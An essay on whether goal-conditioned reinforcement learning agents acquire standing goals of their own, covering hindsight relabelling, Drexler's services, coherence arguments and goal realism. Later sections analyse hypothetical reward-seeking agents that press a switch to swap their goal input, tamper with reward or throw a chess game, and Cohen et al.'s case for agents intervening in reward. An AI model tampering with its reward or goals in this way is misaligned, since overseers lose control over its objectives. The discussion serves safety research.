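# Do reinforcement learning agents that can pursue any supplied goal have goals of their own?

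## How an agent is given its goal as an input

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. For much of the field's history, an agent learned a single task, and its designers decided what counted as success before training began. Some newer agents receive a description of a goal as input, along with their observations, and can achieve many goals they never encountered in training. Two examples from DeepMind are the XLand agents, which play games in simulated three-dimensional worlds, and SIMA, which follows instructions in video games. People readily say that such an agent wants whatever goal it is currently given. Whether it also wants anything it was never given as a goal is a harder question, and stating it clearly requires some of the field's basic concepts.

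### States, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy 2024) sets out the standard account, in which an agent and an environment act on each other in turn. The environment is in some state s, for instance the positions of a robot's joints and of the objects on a table. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The policy, written π, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into actions. In modern agents it is usually a trained neural network that gives a probability for each action, so π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Often the agent sees only part of the state, as when a camera shows one side of a room, and the policy then has to draw on earlier observations. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish, after which the environment resets.

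Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards worth less. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore does slightly better by finishing sooner. An agent trained on many goals with discounted rewards will tend to hurry under all of them.

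Many learning methods work by estimating returns. The value function V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s onwards. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the return it can expect from s if it takes action a first. An agent with accurate Q-values for the best available policy doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can take the action with the highest value in each state.

### One reward function, or one for each goal

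Ordinarily, the reward function stays the same throughout training, and the agent's input doesn't include the goal. A policy rewarded for opening doors learns to open doors, and an engineer who wants them closed has to train it again. *Autotelic Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Agent Environments* (Nisioti, Masquil et al., 2023) uses a household robot to illustrate the problem. The robot should be rewarded for turning on the oven if its task is to prepare food, but penalized if its task is to make sure the tenant can safely leave for the weekend.

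Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives each goal g its own reward function and supplies g to the policy as an input, written π(a | s, g). The *supplied goal* is the goal the agent receives from outside for its current task, and the *goal input* is the channel through which it arrives. Each training episode begins by sampling a starting state and a goal, which stays fixed until the episode ends. During the episode, that goal's reward function alone determines the reward, and training raises the average return over all the goals sampled. The agent's *competence* is how well it achieves its supplied goals. The environment's dynamics are the same for every goal. Murphy uses a separate term, multi-task learning, for agents that face different dynamics as well as different rewards.

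The reward can be removed after training, because the finished policy needs only the state s and the goal g to act. Its weights are the same whether g specifies a meal or a cold oven. "The agent's goal" can therefore mean either the current goal input, which changes from episode to episode, or something in the fixed weights that shapes what the agent does under every input. Nobody disputes that these agents have goals in the first sense.

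### One network for all goals

The idea of a single agent with many goals is older than deep learning. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) traces it to work by Leslie Kaelbling in 1993. Horde, a 2011 system, kept a separate value function for every goal and updated them all from one stream of experience. *Universal Value Function Approximators* (Schaul, Horgan and colleagues, 2015) replaced these separate functions with one network, V(s, g), which takes both the state s and the goal g as inputs.

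Such a network can handle goals it never trained on because similar goals have similar value functions. If the goals are squares in a maze, the value of standing on a square depends on how many steps it is from the goal, and moving the goal one square over changes most of those values only a little. A network that has learned the values for one goal has therefore learned most of what it needs for the goal next to it. Value functions learned separately for each goal cannot share knowledge in this way.

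In Schaul and colleagues' main design, one part of the network turns the state into a short list of numbers, another part does the same for the goal, and a simple operation such as a dot product combines the two lists into a value. They put known values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, found short lists that approximately reproduced the table, and then trained the two parts of the network to produce those lists. In a maze of four rooms, three numbers per list captured much of the structure. One number seemed to separate corners from interiors, and the other two together seemed to encode the room.

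Further tests used goals the network had not seen. In a small grid world, training on a random half of the possible goals gave useful performance on the other half. A harder test used the four-room maze, with training goals in three rooms and test goals in the fourth. The policy scored 24%, where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the best possible. Even this score depended on the network having seen the fourth room's squares as states, though never as goals. In the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man, where each pellet on the screen served as a goal, a network trained on 29 pellets produced roughly correct value maps for other pellets.

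These experiments are small, and later agents generalise much further, but they support the explanation that an agent copes with a new goal to the extent that it resembles familiar ones, without any aim behind those goals. The mathematics still allows such an aim, because a function of s and g can contain a part that depends on s alone, and that part would favour the same states under every goal. An accurate value function sometimes needs such a part even when the agent has no preference for those states in themselves. For example, the middle of an open room is nearer to goals, on average, than a corner is, so an accurate value function will tend to rate the middle higher.

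### Learning from the wrong outcome

An untrained agent with a demanding goal almost never succeeds, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced a way for agents to learn from failed attempts. The paper compares this to a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so the player can still learn from it how to hit that spot.

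A robot arm might be given the goal of pushing a box to point A, with a reward of −1 for each step that leaves the box away from its target and 0 for a step that leaves it there. On the tenth step the box reaches B instead, and the episode ends. The training program first stores the episode with A as the goal and ten rewards of −1. It then stores the same ten steps with B as the goal and recomputes the rewards, which changes the last one to 0. The network learns very little from the first copy, but the second is an example of success, from which it learns which pushes lead to B when B is the goal.

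The substitution is valid because the goal affected only the robot's choice of actions. The box and the table behave the same way whatever the goal, so the record of what each push did remains accurate under any label. The learning algorithm must be "off-policy", meaning it can learn from actions its own policy might not have chosen. Q-learning, which is off-policy, moves the estimate Q(s, a, g) towards r + γ · max Q(s′, a′, g), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. This requires only the record of a single step.

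Andrychowicz and colleagues first tried relabelling on a toy problem. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one of them, and the goal is a target pattern. With 40 bits there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that flips bits at random will practically never hit the target. A standard Q-learning agent solved the problem only up to 13 bits, but with relabelling it solved it up to 50. The base algorithm solved none of three simulated robot-arm tasks (pushing, sliding and lifting), but with relabelling it solved all three almost perfectly. A lifting policy transferred to a physical robot succeeded in two out of five trials, and in five out of five after it was retrained with noise added to the observations.

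The researchers also tried a more obvious remedy, a reward that increased as the object got closer to its target, but it failed on every task. Some agents learned not to touch the box at all, apparently because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced their reward. No target position required avoiding the box, so this is a small early example of a habit that came from the scoring rather than from any of the goals.

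Relabelling itself does not favour any outcome. The box at B counts as a failure in one copy of the episode and as a success in the other, because reward depends on whether the outcome matches the goal input.

Both methods are still in use. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, call hindsight replay ubiquitous for goals that an agent either achieves or does not, and they name the ordinary design, in which the network takes the goal as an input, after the universal value functions of 2015. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends relabelling to robot policies that take in camera images and a written instruction. In one example, the robot is told to put the green container in the bowl but puts the tape in instead. A final position can serve directly as a goal, but a matching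 instruction has to be worked out from what the robot did. A separate vision-language model reviews the video and either writes a fitting instruction or rejects the attempt as accidental motion. On a physical arm, success at the original task rose from 0% to 56% within 160 attempts, against 22% for a standard method without relabelling.

Xu and colleagues also compared how probable the robot's actions were under the new instruction and under the one it had received. For a single step the median ratio was 0.94, so the instruction made little difference. When the ratios were multiplied over all the steps up to a given point, the median fell to about two in a trillion. A long run of actions can therefore reveal a great deal about which goal a policy is following, even though a single action reveals almost nothing.

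Matthews and colleagues also built a network that takes in only the state and outputs action-values for all 512 goals of a game at once. The supplied goal is used only afterwards, to select which values to use. This let the network learn about every goal from every step, though it ran 34% slower than learning about one goal. It did well on hard goals but could fall behind on easy ones, probably because it had to spread its capacity over all the goals. The best results came from pairing it with an ordinary goal-conditioned network.

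### Conditions, instructions and target states

Colas and colleagues define a goal for these agents as a compact description that the policy can take as input, paired with a function that measures achievement. The description usually takes one of three forms.

The description of a goal can be a logical condition, which is either true or false of the situation. The 512 goals that Matthews and colleagues used in the game Craftax are conditions such as having five pieces of wood or standing next to a furnace. Craftax generates a new world for every episode, so the agent never sees the same view twice, and a target view would be useless as a goal. XLand's goals are also conditions. The description can also be an instruction in ordinary language, like the one about the green container. SIMA receives its goals this way. The third form is a target state that the agent has to bring about, such as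 a position on a map.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, trained simulated bodies to reach target positions without demonstrations or hand-made rewards. The networks learned partly from pairing each state with states that the agent reached later in the same run, a method closely related to hindsight relabelling. With a network four layers deep, a humanoid figure fell or threw itself towards the target. With 16 layers it walked upright, and with 256 layers it vaulted a wall in a maze. The target specified only a position, so how the figure got there depended on the depth of the network and the behaviour it had learned in training.

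A target state can also specify more than the task requires. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) trained an agent to drive a small car up a hill, using goals that named both a position and a speed. The task only required passing a certain position, at any speed, so their method left out many ways of completing it. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) extends hindsight relabelling to sets of acceptable states for a similar reason, arguing that the choice of representation determines what anyone can ask the agent to do.

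Even when the target is precise, "reaching" it can mean different things. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings that researchers often conflate. The agent may earn reward for every moment it spends at the goal, only for being there at an exact time, or for getting there once before a deadline. The paper proves that these can have different best policies in the same environment. Depending on which applies, an agent that has to cross a river may do best to risk a jump that rarely succeeds or to take a slow bridge. Training therefore rewards a particular attitude to risk and delay that the goal input doesn't specify, and an observer who saw only that input could easily mistake this attitude for a preference of the agent's own.

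### Two meanings of "intrinsic"

The field's talk of intrinsic motivation seems to promise agents with goals of their own, but the term mostly describes how an agent trains. Colas and colleagues distinguish two families of method. The first adds a bonus for meeting something new or surprising, so that the agent explores when ordinary rewards are rare. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes the total reward at step t as

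r = rᵉ + ηₜ · rⁱ

where rᵉ is the reward for the task, rⁱ is the bonus, and ηₜ is a weight that designers can shrink towards zero as training goes on. If the bonus persists, it may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task.

In the second family, the agent picks its own practice goals and learns to achieve them. Colas and colleagues call such agents *autotelic*, from the Greek for "self" and "end". In a simple case, Åström and colleagues trained agents that ignored all external reward. These agents chose goals at random, from parts of the environment they had seldom visited, or from parts where they had an intermediate success rate. After training, a user could direct them to any observation from the environment. Åström and colleagues note that such an agent does not value any goal above the others. The agents of Nisioti and colleagues also chose their own goals in training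 and were assigned goals in evaluation.

An autotelic agent can set its own practice goals and still have no lasting preference among outcomes. Whether an agent counts as autotelic also depends on what is considered part of it. Colas and colleagues discuss Agent57, a game-playing system in which a separate mechanism chooses, before each episode, how much weight to give novelty. If that mechanism is considered part of the agent, Agent57 becomes autotelic, with no change to its code or behaviour. A distinction that depends on where the boundary is drawn cannot settle whether an agent has a goal in any sense that would help predict what it does.

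A more useful notion is the *standing goal*: an outcome that the agent pursues whatever goal is supplied, and for which it will give up some success at the supplied goal. Imagine a delivery robot that passes the same window on every trip. If the window is on the way, or if all routes are equally good, the habit is not a standing goal, because the robot gives up nothing for it. If the robot makes a detour to the window on every kind of errand and arrives late because of it, the definition begins to fit. The simplest model is an agent that acts as though its reward were R(g) + w · R(h), where g changes with each task, h never changes, and w is greater than zero. This has the same form as the exploration bonus above. That bonus would give the agent a standing goal if the agent kept seeking novelty after training and was less successful at its tasks as a result, but not otherwise.

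Under this definition, a policy that earned the best possible return on every supplied goal would show no standing goal over those goals in that environment, because it would give up no return to pursue anything else. Actual agents earn less than the best possible return, which may be because they lack skill or because they are pursuing something else. They also receive goals and enter environments that their training didn't cover. This leaves open whether competence over many supplied goals implies a standing goal.

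## The case that such agents have no goals of their own

One view is that an agent can be competent at pursuing goals without having any of its own. On this view, a goal-conditioned policy is a tool that people can point at many targets, much as a navigation program plans a route to any address the driver enters. People who hold this view can accept that the agent acts skilfully and copes with surprises. They claim only that all of this skill serves the supplied goal and that the agent has no further aim.

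### Services instead of minds

The best-known form of this view comes from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler objected that studies of very advanced AI usually model it as a rational agent with a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how much the agent wants them. Theorists first developed that picture as an idealised model of human decision makers. Drexler instead treats AI systems as products of research and development that provide services by performing tasks. In a 2018 talk at EA Global, he described such a system as doing something that someone supposedly wants "in bounded time with bounded resources".

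A translation program fits this description easily. An agent that follows almost any instruction fits it less obviously, but AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has argued that breadth makes no difference. *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (Shah, 2019) lists several alternatives to an AI that optimises a single goal over the long term, including a "goal-conditioned policy with common sense". People would set its goals by asking, and it would interpret their requests pragmatically. It would let them replace its current goal, even though it would then fail to achieve that goal, because common sense indicates that people want to be able to do this. The list also includes Drexler's services. One service might plan an hour of work, and another might carry out the next step and leave instructions for the one after, so that a long project gets done although no component plans more than an hour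 ahead.

Shah concedes that both designs can also be described as having goals. The first could count as having one goal, to follow human orders without doing anything people would call crazy, and the services could count as jointly maximising their total reward over all time. Shah dislikes these descriptions because they revive the worry that a slightly wrong goal would lead to disaster. Shah thinks the worry would probably be justified for a system that could maximise any function and then had one programmed in, but that engineers may be able to build systems differently. That possibility is a reason to explore other designs, but it doesn't show which description is true of an existing agent.

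### Every policy maximises something

According to a well-known argument, a capable agent must have a utility function, and therefore a goal. Such an agent won't make choices that leave it worse off by its own standards, and theorems show that an agent whose choices meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximised expected utility.

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, attacked the last step. Take any policy at all, write h for everything that has happened so far, and define

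U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise.

The policy scores 1 at every step and any other policy scores less, so it maximises U. A robot that only twitches also maximises a function like this, and so does an agent that always picks the action whose name begins with "A". If h includes the goal input, an XLand agent does too, and its U stays the same from one episode to the next. But nobody can write down such a function without already knowing what the policy does in every situation, so the function can't help predict the policy's behaviour.

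Katja Grace (2021) accepted part of this in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but argued that coherence still pushes an agent towards having goals. Reinforcement learning does exert such a push. An agent that trades wood for stone, stone for iron and iron back for wood wastes steps and earns less reward, so training discourages these cycles. In a goal-conditioned agent, though, training encourages consistency only under each supplied goal, and the goals can still conflict with one another. For example, an agent that gathers wood under one instruction and burns it under the next loses no reward in either episode.

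In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), Shah suggests that an informative description of an agent's goal should predict what the agent does in situations it hasn't met. Shah compares two programs that play noughts and crosses identically, one by searching through possible games and the other by looking up each move in a table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the one using the table loses to any reasonable opponent. "It is trying to win" was therefore a useful description of only the searching program. For a goal-conditioned agent, the prediction changes with the goal input.

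Shah at first concluded that an agent whose goals all come from somebody else isn't goal-directed. In a later reply beneath the post, Shah stopped using that label but still thought it important whether an agent's goals come from somebody else. Dropping the label seems right, because an agent that pursues a supplied goal does pursue a goal. People still disagree about whether it also pursues any others.

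### Goals as patterns in behaviour

A more radical version denies that there is any inner object for training to install. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) argue against the fear that AI systems will scheme, that is, behave well in order to pursue hidden aims later. They reject what they call goal realism, the view that a goal is something inside the system that explains its behaviour. In one version, which they take from the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, a "goal slot" is separate from a "goal-achieving engine", and changing the slot's contents smoothly redirects the engine. Belrose and Pope favour goal reductionism, the view that a network learns many habits, each triggered by its context, which people may or may not find it convenient to summarise as a goal.

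Belrose and Pope give several reasons to doubt that such agents have goals of their own. They argue that a cleanly separate slot for the goal is inefficient, because the network can't specialise and has to keep information that is useless for the current goal in case another goal needs it. Even a system with an explicit objective, they argue, may not behave as though it wanted that objective achieved. In their example, a hospital program generates many plans for an operation, scores each for the risk of a malpractice suit and picks the plan with the lowest score. They expect a harder search to produce plans that exploit flaws in the scoring, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than ingenious schemes to prevent lawsuits. They also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's question of whether a frog snaps at flies or at small black dots. Where most black dots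 are flies, both descriptions fit the frog's snapping, and Belrose and Pope see no further fact about which one the frog is aiming at.

The objection that a goal slot is inefficient applies poorly to goal-conditioned agents, since their designers build the slot in deliberately and accept the inefficiency. It can still count against a second slot, one that training fills with a goal nobody supplied. Reductionism is also less reassuring than it seems. If a goal is only a pattern in behaviour, then the delivery robot that delays its deliveries with detours to the window has a standing goal in the only sense a reductionist recognises. Belrose and Pope leave open which learned patterns gain influence in situations unlike training, so their view makes the question one about behaviour but does not answer it. Belrose later called this part of the essay "an argument in the alternative", since the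 essay's main objection was to judging an outcome likely merely because it could arise in many ways.

### No outcome pays until someone names a goal

Stronger support for the tool view comes from the details of training. Suppose that the goals are conditions, and that designers supply each condition as often as its negation. In half of the episodes the goal is "the ball is in the red room", and in the other half it is "the ball is not in the red room". The agent earns 1 for every step on which its condition holds. Whatever state s the world is in, exactly one of the two conditions is true, so

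average reward in s = ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = ½.

The same holds for every other pair of conditions, and therefore for all of them together. In episodes of 100 steps, an agent that ignored its goal input would receive an average reward of 50 whether it hid the ball, juggled it or stood still. An agent that satisfied its input at every step would receive 100. Training can therefore raise the average only by making the agent use its input. A fixed preference for the red room would not raise it, because the reward gained in half of the episodes would be lost in the other half.

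The arithmetic is sound, but few training programmes meet its assumptions. In Craftax, an agent might be given the goal of having five pieces of wood. The opposite goal, not having five pieces, is already met before the agent moves, so a designer has little reason to set it. Target positions can also fall to one side. In *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to push a cylinder to a target. One coordinate of the target, measured from a fixed point, always lay between −0.55 and −0.25 in the easiest version of the task, and between 0 and 0.35 in another. Within each version, a habit of pushing towards the side where the targets lie may help with nearly every goal.

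Even a perfectly symmetric set of goals wouldn't show that the agent has no goals of its own, because positions with the same average reward can differ in average value. If the red room's door locks once the ball is inside, the agent earns ½ per step from then on, averaged across the goals. While the ball is in the doorway, the agent can still move it to whichever side the goal requires. Positions that keep both options open are therefore worth more on average, and an agent might learn to favour them, though perhaps only as a means to the goals it receives.

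What a network learns can also differ from what its reward favours. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced image-style classifiers that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones.

These bad networks had weights close to those of a network that ordinary training found, which got 98.5% of new examples right. Belrose and Pope find this reassuring, since training reliably finds networks that generalise well. That is reasonable, but good and bad networks have the same training score, so the reliability must come from the learning method and the network's design. A symmetric reward doesn't guarantee that these are neutral between outcomes.

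### Lessons from goals the agent was not pursuing

Hindsight relabelling suggests another argument. Swaminathan and colleagues give the agent a different target at each of three stages, always through the same input. While the agent gathers experience, the program sends it towards a place it has visited before, picking a new one every 25 steps. To update the policy, the program labels that experience with a state the agent reached later in the run. After training, the user supplies the final goal.

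The update leaves out the target the agent was actually heading for. Since it always assigns credit to an action together with a goal label, it's hard to see how any outcome could acquire a value that holds under every label.

However, the labels come from what the agent did, so they overrepresent places it often reaches and omit places it never reaches. On a task that involved moving a ball, only 3.8% of the recorded steps moved it noticeably, so many of the relabelled goals were probably the spot where the ball already lay.

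Habits can also enter through the way the agent gathers experience. Each temporary target lasted 25 steps, so the agent often arrived early and waited, and relabelling turned the waiting into training examples of staying at a target. On two of the pushing tasks, the trained agents stayed within the target region for 66% and 61% of the steps after first reaching it. The figures were 39% and 36% for agents that had the same kind of input and the same relabelling but had gathered experience by heading straight for the final goal. Staying at a supplied target doesn't reduce the agent's success, so this habit isn't a standing goal. But it shows that a habit can spread to all of an agent's goals without anyone specifying it as a goal.

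### Nothing counts after the reset

The reset at the end of an episode wipes out whatever the agent built, so a policy that spent time preparing for the next episode would gain nothing and would lose the reward it could have earned meanwhile. Swaminathan and colleagues' method explicitly excludes anything after the reset, because the later state that serves as a label must come from the same run. A state's chance of selection is also multiplied by 0.99 for each further step, so a state 500 steps ahead has less than 1% of the weight of the next one.

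A 2026 forum post, *Chess bots do not have goals*, notes that a trained chess program doesn't bait weaker opponents into mistakes, respond to an opponent's illegal moves or seek out more games so that it can win more. The post also points out that the program no longer receives any reward for winning, but this proves little, since a policy keeps the behaviour that reward shaped after the reward stops. The failure to seek out games is better evidence, because a program that wanted victories in general would have a reason to arrange more games if it could, though most chess programs can't.

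The episode argument limits how far ahead an agent's goal is likely to reach, but it doesn't show that the agent has no goal. The delivery robot could aim to visit its window in every episode and be indifferent to what happens after the episode ends. Shah also allows that a bounded, episodic service could be goal-directed. Episodes can also be long, and an agent trained on year-long tasks would have reason to plan a year ahead.

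Training that doesn't reward an agent for caring about the future doesn't necessarily penalize it for doing so. An agent might come to value stacked boxes because stacking them earns reward. If it never has a chance to give up boxes now for boxes after the reset, it never learns from training that the later ones don't count. The symmetry and hindsight arguments have the same weakness, because training works against a standing goal only where pursuing that goal reduces reward during training. For example, if every training route happens to pass a window, a preference for passing the window doesn't reduce reward, and it may become visible only when another route opens.

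### Reversing the input

Swaminathan and colleagues also tested finished policies, by changing the goal input and leaving everything else alone. Their method learns an internal map, ψ, whose distances partly reflect the routes the agent can travel, so that a goal just behind a wall can be far away. The policy receives the current state along with two quantities read from the map:

v = ψ(target) − ψ(current position)
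distance r = |v|, direction d = v / r

The first test used a simulated robot in a U-shaped maze. The robot could thrust forwards and turn but couldn't move sideways, and it kept its momentum. The researchers ran each of three trained policies on 42 pairs of start and goal with four initial headings, for a total of 504 cases. When they supplied the correct direction, the robot reached the goal in 45.8% of cases. When they reversed the direction and left the distance unchanged, it succeeded in one case (0.2%). Success also fell substantially when they supplied a direction of zero, a direction at right angles to the correct one, or the direction of a different goal.

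In a second test, a robot had to push a puck to a target. Reversing the direction in the goal input cut success from 35.9% to 2.9%, but the robot still touched the puck frequently. Touching the puck is useful for almost any goal that involves moving it, so this is weak evidence that the robot had a goal of its own to touch the puck.

Another experiment, in a simpler maze, measured actions directly. The researchers kept the physical state fixed and replaced the final goal with another target. When the new target lay on the shortest route to the goal, the policy's action pointed in a similar direction to before, with an average cosine of 0.789, where 1 means identical directions. When the target was equally far away but off the route, the average was −0.072, meaning the directions were almost unrelated.

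These results are good evidence that the supplied goal steers the agent, but weaker evidence that nothing else does. An agent that mostly pursued the supplied goal but also slightly favored a fixed outcome would still fail when the direction was reversed. The success rates don't record where the robot went instead, so a robot that drifted to the same corner under every wrong input would score as badly as one that followed each false direction. The experiment also can't distinguish a tool without goals from an agent with a single lasting goal of satisfying its input, since that agent would also follow a reversed direction away from the place the user had in mind.

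## The case that they acquire one lasting goal, to satisfy whatever goal they are given

Another view is that such an agent has one permanent goal, to make the world match its goal input, whatever that input is. Each supplied goal is then an instance of this one goal, much as a taxi driver who drives to twenty destinations in a day may have only the aim of taking passengers where they ask to go.

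### One reward function for every goal

The argument begins with a change of notation. Instead of giving each goal g its own reward function, a theorist can count the goal as one more fact about the agent's situation, alongside the state of the world, s. The enlarged state is the pair x = (s, g), and a single reward function then covers every task:

r(x) = r(s, g) = 1 if s satisfies g, and 0 otherwise.

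Suppose the only goals are "the ball is in the red room" and "the ball is not in the red room". With two possible positions and two goals, the reward function has four entries. It gives a reward of 1 when the ball's position matches the goal input and 0 when it doesn't. All four entries stay the same when the goal changes.

Treating the goal g as part of the state, so that x = (s, g), requires no other change to training. The policy π(a | s, g) becomes π(a | x), with the same network and the same inputs. The return averaged over all goals becomes the expected return on one ordinary task. If a door-opening robot wants open doors because its reward function rewarded nothing else, then by the same reasoning a goal-conditioned agent wants to satisfy whatever goal it is currently given.

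This description is more informative than Shah's utility function, which rewards a policy for doing whatever it does anyway. Designers can write down r(s, g) before training starts, and anyone who knows it can predict that a competent agent will pursue a goal it has never encountered. But someone who thinks the agent just wants its current goal would make the same prediction. In ordinary training, an action can change the state s but not the goal g, so satisfying whatever goal is supplied and bringing about the outcome that g names require the same actions. The notation also doesn't specify whether the policy is one agent or many.

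*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006) contains an early form of this idea. It defines intelligence in terms of success at goals, which requires an agent to know what its goal is. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would assume that the agent understands language. The paper uses a reward signal instead. The agent's goal is then always to get as much reward as possible, so it is fixed "in a sense", although what earns reward can differ between environments. A goal-conditioned agent in training receives both a goal input and a reward signal, so its one lasting goal could be to achieve whatever goal it is given or to get as much reward as possible.

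### Three agents and a switch

An *outcome-seeker* wants the outcome specified by its input. If the input is "fetch the ball", it wants the ball fetched. A *satisfaction-seeker* wants the world to match its goal input, whatever that input is. A *reward-seeker* wants reward and uses the input as a clue about how to get it. In ordinary training, the scoring program gives reward exactly when the world matches the input, and the input never changes during an episode, so all three behave alike.

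A switch can distinguish an agent whose lasting goal is to satisfy whatever goal it is given from one whose goal is just the supplied goal. Suppose the supplied goal is A, and the agent has a 0.3 chance of achieving it. Pressing the switch replaces A with B in the goal input and makes A impossible for the rest of the episode. The agent would then achieve B with probability 0.9. Assume the agent knows all this, and count a success as 1.

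| Agent | Value of leaving the switch alone | Value of pressing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-seeker | 0.3 | 0 | Never presses |
| Satisfaction-seeker | 0.3 | 0.9 | Always presses |
| Reward-seeker, when reward follows the displayed goal | 0.3 | 0.9 | Presses |
| Reward-seeker, when reward still follows A | 0.3 | 0 | Doesn't press |

The outcome-seeker judges the future by A because it wants A when it chooses, though it would readily pursue B if somebody else pressed the switch. The satisfaction-seeker gives up its chance at the supplied goal for something it would seek under any input, so its aim meets the definition of a standing goal. The reward-seeker's choice depends on the scoring program, so experimenters would have to run the test both ways, and the agent would have to know which version it was in.

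An agent could also care about both the outcome and satisfying whatever goal it is given. If it gives weight w to satisfaction and 1 − w to the outcome, leaving the switch alone is still worth 0.3, while pressing it is worth 0.9w. The agent presses only if w is more than a third, so one that refused at these odds might still care quite a lot about satisfaction. If the chance of achieving A fell to 0.03, any weight above a thirtieth would make it press.

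*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) recommends separating the form of a goal representation from its meaning, a distinction from linguistics and logic. In those terms, the switch changes the sentence in the goal input, which is all the satisfaction-seeker needs, but it does not bring about what the original sentence meant.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyses similar choices by agents that learn their reward function while acting on it. In its main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its goal. The banker's reward function gives 10 and the doctor's gives 1, so a child who knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" asks the mother. Such an agent will even choose an action that lowers its reward under every reward function it might adopt. Suppose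 that asking the mother subtracts 1 under either function. The child then gets 9 instead of 10 under the banker's function and 0 instead of 1 under the doctor's, but still asks her, because 9 as a banker is more than 1 as a doctor.

Their chess example is closer to the switch. A coin toss decides which colour the agent plays, and the agent normally earns reward if that colour wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded for losing instead. Losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes that choice and throws the game.

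Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process "uninfluenceable" if the reward function depends only on the environment and lies outside the agent's control. Ordinary goal-conditioned training meets this condition because the program draws the goal g before the agent acts. The agent therefore can't manipulate its goal during training, so nobody can tell from training whether it would do so if it could.

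*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) writes the reward as R(S; Θ), where Θ is a parameter that the agent may be able to change. If Θ is the goal input, this is the enlarged state with a switch added. One remedy the paper examines, current-RF optimization, makes the agent judge future states by its current reward function, not the one it will have then. In the switch example, this would turn a satisfaction-seeker into an outcome-seeker. Both papers start from idealised agents that maximise reward, so they show how a satisfaction-seeker or reward-seeker would behave, but not that training produces one.

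### Reading the goal as a clue about reward

Soon after DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) introduced the XLand agents, a reader on an AI safety forum interpreted them as reward-seekers. The reader liked that the agents took goal descriptions as inputs but thought they used them only as information about how to get reward, and concluded that this approach wouldn't produce "corrigible" agents, meaning ones that accept correction from people. A commenter on *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained* agreed that the agents receive goals but denied that they receive them in language, arguing that language would require a looser connection between words and the rest of the system.

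The interpretation that the agents sought reward was based on how DeepMind had trained them, but the same training could have produced agents that sought the outcomes themselves. A trained policy acts without any scoring program, yet it could have learned to behave as though one were running. Only a test in which scoring well and achieving the goal required different actions would show whether it had.

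Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently capable agent would have grounds to take reward itself as its goal. They consider an idealised agent that must infer its goal from what it observes. People send it a large reward to indicate that something about the world is satisfactory. The agent may suppose that the reward reports on the world, or that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself. Because the satisfactory state and the reward have always occurred together, no observation can refute the second hypothesis.

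An agent in this position has a reason to experiment by interfering with its reward. Suppose it gives a 1% probability to the hypothesis that only the sending of the reward matters, and would gain 1,000 units of reward if this were true. The expected gain is 10 units, so any experiment that loses less than that is worthwhile. A goal input adds another possible interpretation of the reward. During training, three things happen together: the ball is in the red room, its position matches the input, and the reward arrives. Any of them might be what counts.

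In the published abstract, Cohen and colleagues say that the ambiguity arises "given a few assumptions". These include that the agent has no strong bias towards the idea that reward reflects the state of the world, that it loses little by experimenting, and that it plans rationally under uncertainty. Cohen has since accepted that an agent that had seen only chessboards would probably have such a bias, because a world consisting of a chessboard is much simpler to describe than one that also contains a computer and a memory cell for the score. The XLand agents are in a similar position, since everything they observe comes from inside a simulated game. Their weights also stop changing after training, so they can't keep revising what they have learned about reward. The argument applies better to agents that work in the ordinary world, plan far ahead and keep learning there.

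### What reward does to a network

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner objects that trained agents do not, in general, try to maximise reward. Turner treats reward as an event that changes the network. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts litter in a bin. The learning algorithm strengthens the computations that led the robot to do this, such as recognising litter and moving the gripper towards it. If the robot wasn't thinking about the button, the algorithm had no such thought to strengthen. When the robot later finds out what the button does, its existing habits give it no reason to press it. Pressing the button would train the robot to press it again and leave the litter on the floor.

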